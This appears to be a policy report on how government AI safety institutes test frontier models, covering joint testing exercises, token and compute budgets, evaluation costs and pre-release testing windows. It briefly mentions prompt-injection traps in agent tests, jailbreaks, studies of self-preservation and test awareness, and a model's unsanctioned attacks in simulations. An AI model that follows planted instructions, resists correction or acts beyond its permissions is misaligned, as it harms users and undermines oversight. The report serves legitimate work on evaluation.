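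The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from testing chat to testing agents. The American institute did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Each agent had 156 tasks per language. Some were requests to do something harmful, and others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

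The larger of the two models passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. A failure did not always mean that the agent had done harm, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in execution failures. The institutes treated the scores as less important than what they learned about testing. Their automated graders did worse than in the second exercise, with verdicts that differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, although the models and tasks were different.

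UK AISI led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU AI Office. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. After agreeing on a common set-up, each institute changed different settings, such as the randomness of the model's output or the number of tokens it could use. Testing two models ten times on every task takes 2,380 runs even without changing any settings, so dividing the variations among three institutes considerably reduced the computing each one needed.

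In the joint exercise, most of the settings made little difference. Allowing five million tokens instead of 2.5 million produced hardly any more successes, and ten attempts gave little more certainty than five. An institute using similar models and tasks could therefore have halved its number of runs. Newer models may behave differently, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 73 million tokens, far beyond the range the exercise covered.

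The publication dates give only a rough idea of how long the exercises took. The second set of results came three months after the first, and the third came five months after that. The third exercise used lessons from the second, so most of the work on it probably fell within those five months. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but the joint exercises were designed to improve methods rather than to meet a launch date.

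Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise by October 2026. Smaller partnerships may be easier to arrange. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint evaluation of whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise.

### What sharing saves

Institutes that work together save time mainly by building a test only once. Suppose that a test takes 20 person-weeks to build (a person-week is one person's work for one week) and four more to run on a new model. Two institutes working separately would need 48 person-weeks. If they built the test together and each ran it, they would need 28 plus the time spent on coordination, so they would save time if coordination took less than 20 person-weeks in total.

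They could save another four by having only one institute run the test, but that is a small gain, and they could no longer compare two sets of results. These numbers are invented, but Zero Energy shows a similar imbalance, with five months of building and apparently four days of testing. So it makes sense for institutes to share the work of building tests, but for each to run them where it can.

Some of this sharing happens without a joint exercise. The agent tests of July 2025 used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the American institute did not take part. Contractors can also carry knowledge between governments. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's group, is developing evaluations of biological threats for the EU after winning a contract from CAISI. If the contracts let it reuse its work, both governments could save money, but they might also share any mistake in the tests.

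The other clear benefit of sharing the work is access to speakers of more languages. In the second exercise, two models answered 699 prompts, producing 1,398 answers in each language. If a person needed five minutes to grade each answer, one language would take about three person-weeks and ten would take about 31. A large institute could find that much time, but it would struggle to find qualified native speakers of Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili among its own staff. Kenya also contributed new tasks about phishing and impersonation, which translation could not have provided.

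### What sharing costs

Coordinating the agent exercise created a lot of work. Its members had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools. Sometimes a tool failed because a name was in one language in the task and another in the tool. The institutes held long discussions about which parts of the code to translate, and they still couldn't test every translated function. People also disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

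Institutes can also get different results because they use different methods. In the hacking tests, one model performed noticeably worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other did not. Two institutes with different default settings could therefore get different results for the first model and wrongly attribute the difference to its abilities. Common settings solve this problem, but if every institute uses the same flawed method, comparing their results won't reveal the flaw.

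The best reason to repeat some tests is that a second institute may catch errors the first one missed. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English agent tasks, and Australia and Japan repeated some of the earlier language tests on different systems. A second institute running Zero Energy might have spotted the router error that UK AISI missed in its own review.

The British and American institutes, which have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, also seem to find different things. Transformer found that the developers' published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some vulnerabilities privately, so its tests weren't necessarily worse. Still, the difference is a reason not to save time by having each institute test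 only half of the new models. A model could go to the team that is weaker on a particular risk and be released with a flaw that the other team would have found.

Adan and colleagues worry that joint testing can leave smaller partners dependent on larger ones. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring framework. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people most likely to notice the errors had little control over the grading. The paper recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of the work.

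That would build up the smaller institutes, but it would cost more. Having Singapore run everything is efficient because the other institutes don't need to set up their own systems. The existing arrangement is sensible for finishing one set of tests cheaply, but it isn't enough if the aim is to have more governments that can test a model when they need to.

The need to keep tests secret is the biggest limit on sharing. The second exercise put its prompts on a public website, where any developer could train on them. Publishing prompts does little harm in a study of methods, but it would ruin a test of whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. Even a private test becomes more likely to leak as more institutes hold it.

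Access to an unreleased model is even harder to share. UK AISI has a need-to-know rule, and a developer would also have to agree before a second government could join a pre-release test. This problem did not arise in the first two exercises, where the institutes named the models and all of them were open-weight. An institute without access can use only what the others choose or are allowed to publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

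## How much computing does one evaluation need?

A thorough set of agent tests on one model, with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, uses 10 billion tokens if every attempt takes 10 million. At full prices that would cost $40,000 to $200,000, but judging by UK AISI's bills, the real cost is probably nearer $8,000 to $23,000. The hardest tasks can need ten times as many tokens. These sums are small for the UK institute, but the larger ones would take up much of what CAISI can probably spend on computing. The token budget also affects the result, because a model that runs out of tokens looks weaker than it is.

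### Whose computers run the model?

When an institute tests a closed model, the model usually runs on hardware its developer controls, and the institute sends it requests over a network. The institute needs only ordinary servers to run the tools and simulated networks that the model works with. How much testing it can do depends on how many tokens it may use, how quickly the developer accepts requests, and how much the usage costs.

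An institute needs GPUs, the chips that run and train AI models, to work on models it holds itself. It may run an open-weight model, train one further to see whether that removes its safeguards, or experiment with new safeguards. Tests of a model's skill at AI research can also need GPUs, since the model may have to train other models. A single pass through RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the nonprofit METR, takes 56 to 336 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

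The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5bn of public computing, which presumably means that its work can go ahead of other people's. The £1.5bn is the value of facilities that other researchers and companies also use, so it is a poor guide to the institute's share. There does not seem to be a published figure for the GPU hours the institute receives.

The main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol, formally launched in July 2025, and Dawn in Cambridge. Both belong to the AI Research Resource, which ministers plan to enlarge as part of a £1bn, twenty-fold expansion of public computing over five years, according to the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*.

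Allocations to other users give some idea of scale. Under the UK government's *AI open access call*, which had closed by late September 2026, a project could apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. An access route run by UKRI, the national research funder, had 2 million hours to share among all applicants.

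An allocation of 1.4 million GPU-hours over a year would keep 160 GPUs running day and night. At the $2.50 an hour that the Hugging Face article assumes for an H100, it would be worth about $3.5m. Even the smallest allocation, 50,000 GPU-hours, would cover nearly 150 of the most demanding passes through RE-Bench. So if UK AISI gets anything like what a large outside project can get, a shortage of GPUs probably doesn't limit its tests of open-weight models. Large training experiments could still use up such an allocation quickly.

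CAISI rents computing for at least some of its work. It used H200 and B200 GPUs in the cloud to evaluate the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4. In February 2026, NIST began looking for companies to run open-weight models for it. NIST wrote in its notice that CAISI "requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services", according to Hansen's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*. NIST expected to award a contract by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

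CAISI, a small institute, would require its supplier to host a new model within a few business days of its release and to let CAISI increase its use quickly without reserving all the capacity in advance. NIST's *AI model hosting and inference* adds that the supplier must keep no data and let CAISI prompt the model without filters, and should charge normal industry prices.

The speed of an evaluation matters because interest in a new model is immediate. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot AI announced the open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability seven days later.

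NIST also asked suppliers for a checklist to confirm that they were serving each model correctly. Some cheap hosts store a model's parameters in a compressed form, which may change the model's performance. CAISI guarded against such errors with DeepSeek V4 by first reproducing the developer's score on a standard science test.

### Why a single attempt can use millions of tokens

A language model has no memory between the steps of an agent task, so the software normally resends the whole transcript at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, about the length of a long novel. But the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total, because it processed 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on.

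The total therefore grows faster than the number of steps. *Proof of Time* (2026), which describes a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, reports this effect when the limit on an agent's messages rose from 15 to 30 and then to 50. The growth slows once the transcript fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The software then has to drop or summarise earlier steps, and each new step uses about as much computing as the last.

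Most of those 10 million tokens are repeats. Providers can store the model's processing of earlier text, which is called caching, and charge much less when the model reads that text again. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what agents can build on a fixed budget, counts a cached token as one-tenth of a new input token and an output token as two new input tokens. With those weights, the 100-step run would count as roughly 1.3 million tokens instead of 10 million. A token budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also says how it counts tokens.

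### UK AISI's experiments with larger budgets

In March 2026, UK AISI published experiments it had run with the security company Irregular. Both organisations gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Earlier models had tended to lose track of the task, so extra tokens raised costs without doing much to improve results. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released from about November 2025 could make use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget.

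About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, so going from 20 million to 40 million tokens helped about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, but took twice as many additional tokens. UK AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

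McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, extended the work beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also included the institute's existing data from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models across seven tests.

Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback after every answer on whether it was right and five without. The model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. The five new benchmarks alone required nearly 24,000 attempts. The hacking data came only from attempts with feedback.

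| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Effect of going beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Software | 86 | 10 million | +1.3 points (from 7.3 million) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 100 | 30 million | +0.3 points (from 16 million) |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 10 million | +11.7 points (from 1 million) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million | +11.9 points (from 64,000) |
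| HealthBench Hard | Medicine | 100 | 10 million | +0.3 points (from 16,000) |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Hacking | 71 | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones | Hacking | 1, with 32 steps | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

McFadyen and colleagues use "still improving" for any gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points either side of the average.

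*More compute, more capability*, UK AISI's later summary for general readers, reports a larger gain on the two software benchmarks. Performance rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results can both be true because they start from different budgets. Raising a low budget helps a lot, but many software evaluations already allow several million tokens, and adding more improves performance little.

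More tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. In medicine, models had no comparable way to check their answers, and every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. The Hugging Face article also reports that in tests by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project that compares AI agents, a setting that makes models reason for longer reduced accuracy in most runs. An institute therefore doesn't need a huge token budget for every question set, but it probably does for hacking tests.

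### Longer tasks need more tokens

UK AISI also compared the number of tokens a task needs with the time a skilled person would take to do it. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and counted the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. The relationship was a power law, with the tokens needed proportional to the human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. If the power is 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if it is 0.7, the task needs about 1.6 times as many.

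The institute's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted power law. If an hour-long task needed 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task would need about 26 million with an exponent of 0.7 and 80 million with an exponent of 1.0, both far short of billions. Some work may still need that many. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on a job that would take an engineer weeks. But the power law alone doesn't justify planning for billions.

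The trend has a lot of scatter and cannot include tasks that no model has solved. Still, it fits The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An institute that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no successes, even in a thousand attempts.

### What a low limit does to the results

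A score from a limited budget is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a higher limit can only add successes. For example, a 36-hour limit would have turned most of GPT-6 Astra's successes on Zero Energy into failures.

This holds as long as someone can tell when the model has succeeded. A hacker usually can, because the attack either works or doesn't. In medicine, a model may reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues found lower scores on most benchmarks when they counted only a model's first or last answer instead of its best.

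A low token limit also distorts comparisons between models. UK AISI measures a model's "80% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase in tokens raised the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The gap grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, although the ratio between the two horizons rose only from about 3 to 3.5.

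A larger token budget also makes progress look faster. With 50 million tokens, the trend for the strongest models of the past year was about 60% steeper than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one. A government that relied on tests at the lower budget would think it had more time to prepare.

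Time limits cause similar problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an experiment that gave agents up to 32 times the normal time on Terminal-Bench. Under the normal limit, OpenAI's models did much better with the company's Codex software than with Terminus-2, another set of agent tools. Most of the difference disappeared when the models had longer to work with Terminus-2, which was slower, so the original scores had mainly measured speed.

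These findings bear on CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, in which it estimated that the best American models were about eight months ahead of the Chinese ones. CAISI limited agents to between 500,000 and 1 million "weighted" tokens per task. If its weights resemble those in *Agent in a Bottle*, that could be several million tokens by UK AISI's count, but still probably well below the 50 million that UK AISI allows for hacking tasks. A larger budget might widen or narrow the gap, depending on which models make better use of long attempts.

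Readers often can't allow for this because evaluators don't report the limits they set. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit. They recommend reporting scores at a range of budgets. This would also help policymakers, since scores at low budgets show what an attacker with little money could do, and scores at high budgets show what a well-funded one could.

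### The bill for 1,000 attempts

The arithmetic is simple. If an institute sets 100 tasks, makes 10 attempts at each and uses 10 million tokens per attempt, it needs

100 × 10 × 10 million = 10 billion tokens.

At $4 to $20 per million tokens, an evaluation that uses 10 billion tokens costs $40,000 to $200,000. The upper end is about right for an expensive model at full price. Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, which averages about $16 if 2% of the tokens are output. An evaluation with 1,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost $400,000 to $2m.

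UK AISI's real costs are much lower. McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 for an attempt at The Last Ones, which allows up to 100 million tokens, or $0.80 per million if the attempt uses them all. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, or $2.30 per million. Open-weight models are cheaper still. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists average prices of $0.59 to $0.73 per million tokens at the three cheapest hosts.

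| Price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 attempts at 10 million tokens | Cost of 1,000 attempts at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (full price, high) | $200,000 | $2m |
| $4 (full price, low) | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| $2.30 (Zero Energy) | $23,000 | $230,000 |
| $0.80 (The Last Ones) | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| $0.59 to $0.73 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | $5,900 to $7,300 | $59,000 to $73,000 |

Caching explains most of the difference. In the 100-step example, it would cut the bill by about seven-eighths, from $40,000–$200,000 to roughly $5,000–$25,000. The saving is smaller if the provider deletes the stored text before the agent's next step.

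Many attempts also finish before using their whole token budget. In the March experiments, each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, but UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, only 13% of attempts on TerminalBench used the whole budget, and 5% or less did on the other new benchmarks. An institute can save more by stopping hopeless attempts early.

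At full price, 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each would cost 0.4% to 2% of CAISI's $10m appropriation, and 1,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost 4% to 20%. But most of the $10m has to pay for staff. If computing took the share IFP assumes, just under 7% of the total budget, CAISI would have about $680,000 a year for it.

At the prices UK AISI has paid, $680,000 would buy about 30 to 85 sets of attempts at 10 million tokens, or three to eight at 100 million. At full price, it might not buy one set at 100 million tokens. CAISI's real computing budget could be quite different, and some of it must go on renting GPUs. UK AISI could pay full price for a 100-million-token set with less than 3% of its £66m.

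The example counts only the final, scored attempts in one subject and leaves out elicitation. If the team tried five set-ups on a fifth of the tasks before choosing one, the total would double. Tests in biology or of safeguards would add to that, although many use short questions and so need much less computing.

### Would fewer attempts do?

Making five attempts at each task instead of ten halves the computing needed with little loss of certainty, as in the joint exercise of July 2025. UK AISI's later studies mostly used five. This is a reasonable choice when the result is an average over 100 tasks.

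Running fewer attempts is riskier when successes are rare. If a model can break into a network once in 20 tries on average, a test with ten attempts will miss this 60% of the time, and a test with five will miss it 77% of the time. An attacker who can try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

An institute could instead split the same number of tokens across several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, the shorter attempts raised the share of questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. For long hacking tasks like The Last Ones, cutting attempts short could hide a model's ability altogether, so if money is tight, it is probably better to run fewer attempts than to lower the token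 limit.

### Who pays, and who sets the limit?

Neither government appears to have said who pays when its institute tests a closed model. The developer may waive the charge, since it gets a free safety check. That would remove the largest cost in the calculation above, but the developer would then decide how many tokens the government could have. It might provide enough for a short question set but refuse to provide 100 billion for a hacking test.

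The rate at which an institute can use tokens may be a tighter limit than the total number. Using 10 billion tokens in four days takes about 1.7 million a minute, and using 100 billion takes about 17 million. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at Zero Energy, 100 million tokens take about 21 hours, so the institute would have to keep roughly 220 attempts running at once to reach the higher rate. Even if the institute had the money, the developer would have to set aside enough hardware, perhaps just before a launch, when the developer needs the same hardware for its customers.

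### How these costs compare with other evaluations

HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, with nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per attempt, because most of its tasks are much shorter than UK AISI's. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of $46,000 for 242 evaluations and a median of about $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. The $46,000 is largely a later total for the same leaderboard, although the Hugging Face article treats it as independent confirmation of HAL's figure.

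Harder tests cost more. According to the Hugging Face article, PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, including $400 per paper for the model's work. *Proof of Time* reports total spending of $11,364. Both figures fall in the lower half of the worked example's $8,000 to $23,000 estimate, so that estimate looks reasonable. The choice of agent software can matter as much as the choice of model. On one set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

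Independent researchers already have to limit their tests when each task takes 100 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes a study that gave four agent systems that budget. Cost limited the study to 14 tasks, with five sessions each, which still came to about 28 billion tokens. The Hugging Face article argues that safety institutes, like universities, now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. That seems wrong for UK AISI, at least at the prices it has paid so far. It is more plausible for CAISI, if CAISI wants to repeat the longest tests on every important model.

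## How long does a pre-release test take, and how long do developers allow?

In 2024, UK AISI planned to spend one to two weeks on its lightest test of a new model and several weeks on its deepest. The testing windows on record for UK AISI and CAISI in 2025 and 2026 range from three working days to eight days. That is enough time for automated tests and perhaps a few days of expert work, but not for a full investigation of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

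### UK AISI's three tiers

In a 2024 post on early lessons, AISI set out a plan that divides testing into three tiers. A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next.

Tier 1, the "light" tier, consists of automated tests that UK AISI can run across many subjects in a few days. The whole process, including checking the results and writing the report, takes one to two weeks. UK AISI accepts that these tests are not very accurate and give little confidence that they reveal everything the model can do.

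UK AISI allows one to two weeks for the Tier 2 "standard" tests, which begin when automated results suggest that a model is more capable in a dangerous field than the best earlier model. Staff tune prompts and tools to the model and devise new ways to attack its safeguards. They may also read individual successes and failures closely and bring in experts for some red teaming.

Tier 3 ("elevated") is for a large jump in ability or a worrying Tier 2 result. It involves full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

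These durations are not quite comparable, because UK AISI gives the full time to a finished report only for Tier 1, where checking and reporting seem to add about a week. If they add as much to Tier 2, a standard test takes two to three weeks from first access to finished report. A model that went through every tier in order would need 34 days (three for Tier 1, ten for Tier 2 and 21 for Tier 3), plus the time to finish the last report.

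None of this includes the months that building a test can take.

UK AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state". It did not yet know to what extent a light test could replace a deeper one, or how often a light test would miss a danger. It is unclear whether the institute still uses the tiers in this form.

Automated tests are no longer always quick, as the long runs on Zero Energy show. Run times are also hard to predict. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in just over five hours. That was probably its fastest run, since it is a third of the median that Help Net Security gives. An institute that allowed only that long for each run would soon fall behind schedule.

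### How long developers have allowed

The early public accounts give more detail about what the institutes tested than about how long they had. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the subjects included biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the methods included red teaming and agent tasks. The test was broad, but its turnaround can't be calculated without the date access began.

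More recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, sometimes give dates. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and outside testers had disclosed for models released up to April 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the original research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.

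The table uses that list, except for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose dates come from Diario TI and cover only the Zero Energy test. The list has few entries for government institutes, so the table also includes the independent organisations METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research. A "checkpoint" is a version of a model saved during its development. A blank cell means the value is unknown.

| Model | Tester | Access or testing began | Time for testing | Version tested | Model released |
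|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 6 days | | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 3 weeks | First checkpoint on 10 July | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | Less than a week | Early snapshot | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 2 weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | November 2025 |
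| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 8 days | | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | | 1 week | | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | | 3 working days | | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | | 1 week | | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | | Two checkpoints | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 8 days | Two checkpoints | April 2026 |
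| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | 10 November 2026 | 4 days | Pre-release version | |

The published windows for government testing are short and show no sign of getting longer. But there are only a few of them, and all but one concern Anthropic's models. Other developers may have given the institutes more or less time without publishing the figure.

With three working days, UK AISI could have run the automated Tier 1 tests on Opus 4.6 but could hardly have finished the whole one-to-two-week process. A single run as long as GPT-6 Astra's 42.6-hour median on Zero Energy would take more than half of three full days, leaving no time to repeat it if something went wrong.

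The eight days for Opus 4.5 are closer to the plan. Testing would have finished around 20 November, leaving Anthropic about four days before launch to respond to any late findings. UK AISI could have shared urgent findings earlier.

The institutes do not seem to work through the tiers one after another when time is this short. According to miclchen, CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming. So CAISI must have started its expert work before a full Tier 1 process could have ended.

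An institute can also cope by testing less. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's review of AI companies' safety practices, confirms that UK AISI got Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September. UK AISI studied misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends, including whether the model would act to preserve itself and whether it could tell that it was in a test. A week on this one area doesn't show that a week is enough to cover hacking and biology too.

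OpenAI has given METR more time to test than these government institutes had, at least since the spring of 2025. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, then about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for the o3 work and METR gives three weeks, but both could be right if OpenAI counted working days. METR had its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release and sent preliminary results after about three weeks.

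Some companies report even longer testing periods. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before a release. OpenAI answered two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4.

These answers are hard to compare with the table. The companies supplied them, and each gave the longest period rather than a typical one. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers, so a private contractor may have had the five weeks and a government only a few days. Both companies also capped how much testers could use the models. With a tight daily limit on tokens, three weeks of access can allow less testing than one week without a limit.

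Developers may also allow no time at all. Anthropic gave UK AISI no time to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### How quickly CAISI works once a model is public

The dates of CAISI's assessments of Chinese open-weight models are better documented. CAISI tested these models after their release, but the assessments show how quickly it can work when a developer doesn't set the schedule.

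| Model | Released | Assessment finished | Published | Days from release to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | | At most 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 (inferred) | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 July 2026 | | 23 July 2026 | At most 7 |

The dates for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 come from CAISI. The release date for DeepSeek V4 Pro is an inference from "0424" in Artificial Analysis's name for the model. If that date is right, CAISI tested the model in under a week and published a day or so later.

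These times are upper limits on how long the work took, because CAISI may not have started on the day of release. They also include getting the model to run properly on rented hardware, which CAISI usually doesn't have to do with a closed model.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro impressively quickly, but the evaluation was fairly narrow. CAISI measured the model's ability on nine benchmarks and compared its costs with those of an American model, but the published evaluation did not cover safeguards. CAISI ran only part of a set of 285 hacking challenges and estimated the overall score statistically. It also left one benchmark out of the cost comparison because of technical problems with a run of the American model. CAISI did not attribute either gap to a lack of time, but one would expect such gaps in a test that took a week.

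The hacking results were still missing in July, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same estimate for DeepSeek. A team that moves straight to the next model may never finish testing the previous one.

The GLM-5.2 assessment took about three times as long and covered more. CAISI again used nine capability benchmarks, including a new one with 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code. It also hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack the model while it worked as an agent. CAISI tested 31 publicly known attacks of this kind and used an automated system to search for better ones. It also checked whether the model would answer dangerous questions about hacking and biology, with and without "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

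CAISI must have spent some of the three weeks on set-up. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai offers to users, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that compression had done little harm to its performance. It also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. An evaluator in a hurry could easily miss such a detail and understate the model's ability.

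Nearly all of this work was automated, so by UK AISI's definitions it was a broad Tier 1 test. It took 22 days, compared with the one to two weeks in the British plan. This suggests that two weeks is optimistic for a small institute that wants to cover safeguards as well as capabilities. It doesn't prove that CAISI is slow, because the two institutes differ in size and the tests differ in scope.

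Publication took another nine days. The assessment is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's stock-market value on 17 July, so staff were still editing it after they had "completed" it. The delay can be longer for a closed model, because the institute may have to wait for the launch before publishing. UK AISI's post about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations appeared on 28 September 2026, according to the publications list on its website, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model. A publication date is therefore a poor guide to when an institute finished its work or told the developer.

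### What rules and promises say about time

American policy sets a maximum period for early government access to models, but no minimum. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. A developer could offer three days and still be within the framework, or decline to take part. The order also bars officials from using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

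The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, before the public release. These partners would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure, among other things. If the public release comes a few weeks later, government testers could have more than 30 days in total, provided the developer lets them keep testing.

An earlier draft of the executive order, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* also reports the reduction from 90 days to 30. Ninety days would have been enough for every tier of UK AISI's plan, while 14 would have been enough for a light test and perhaps a hurried standard one.

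The White House did not publish the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it on 4 August, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a highly secure environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it.

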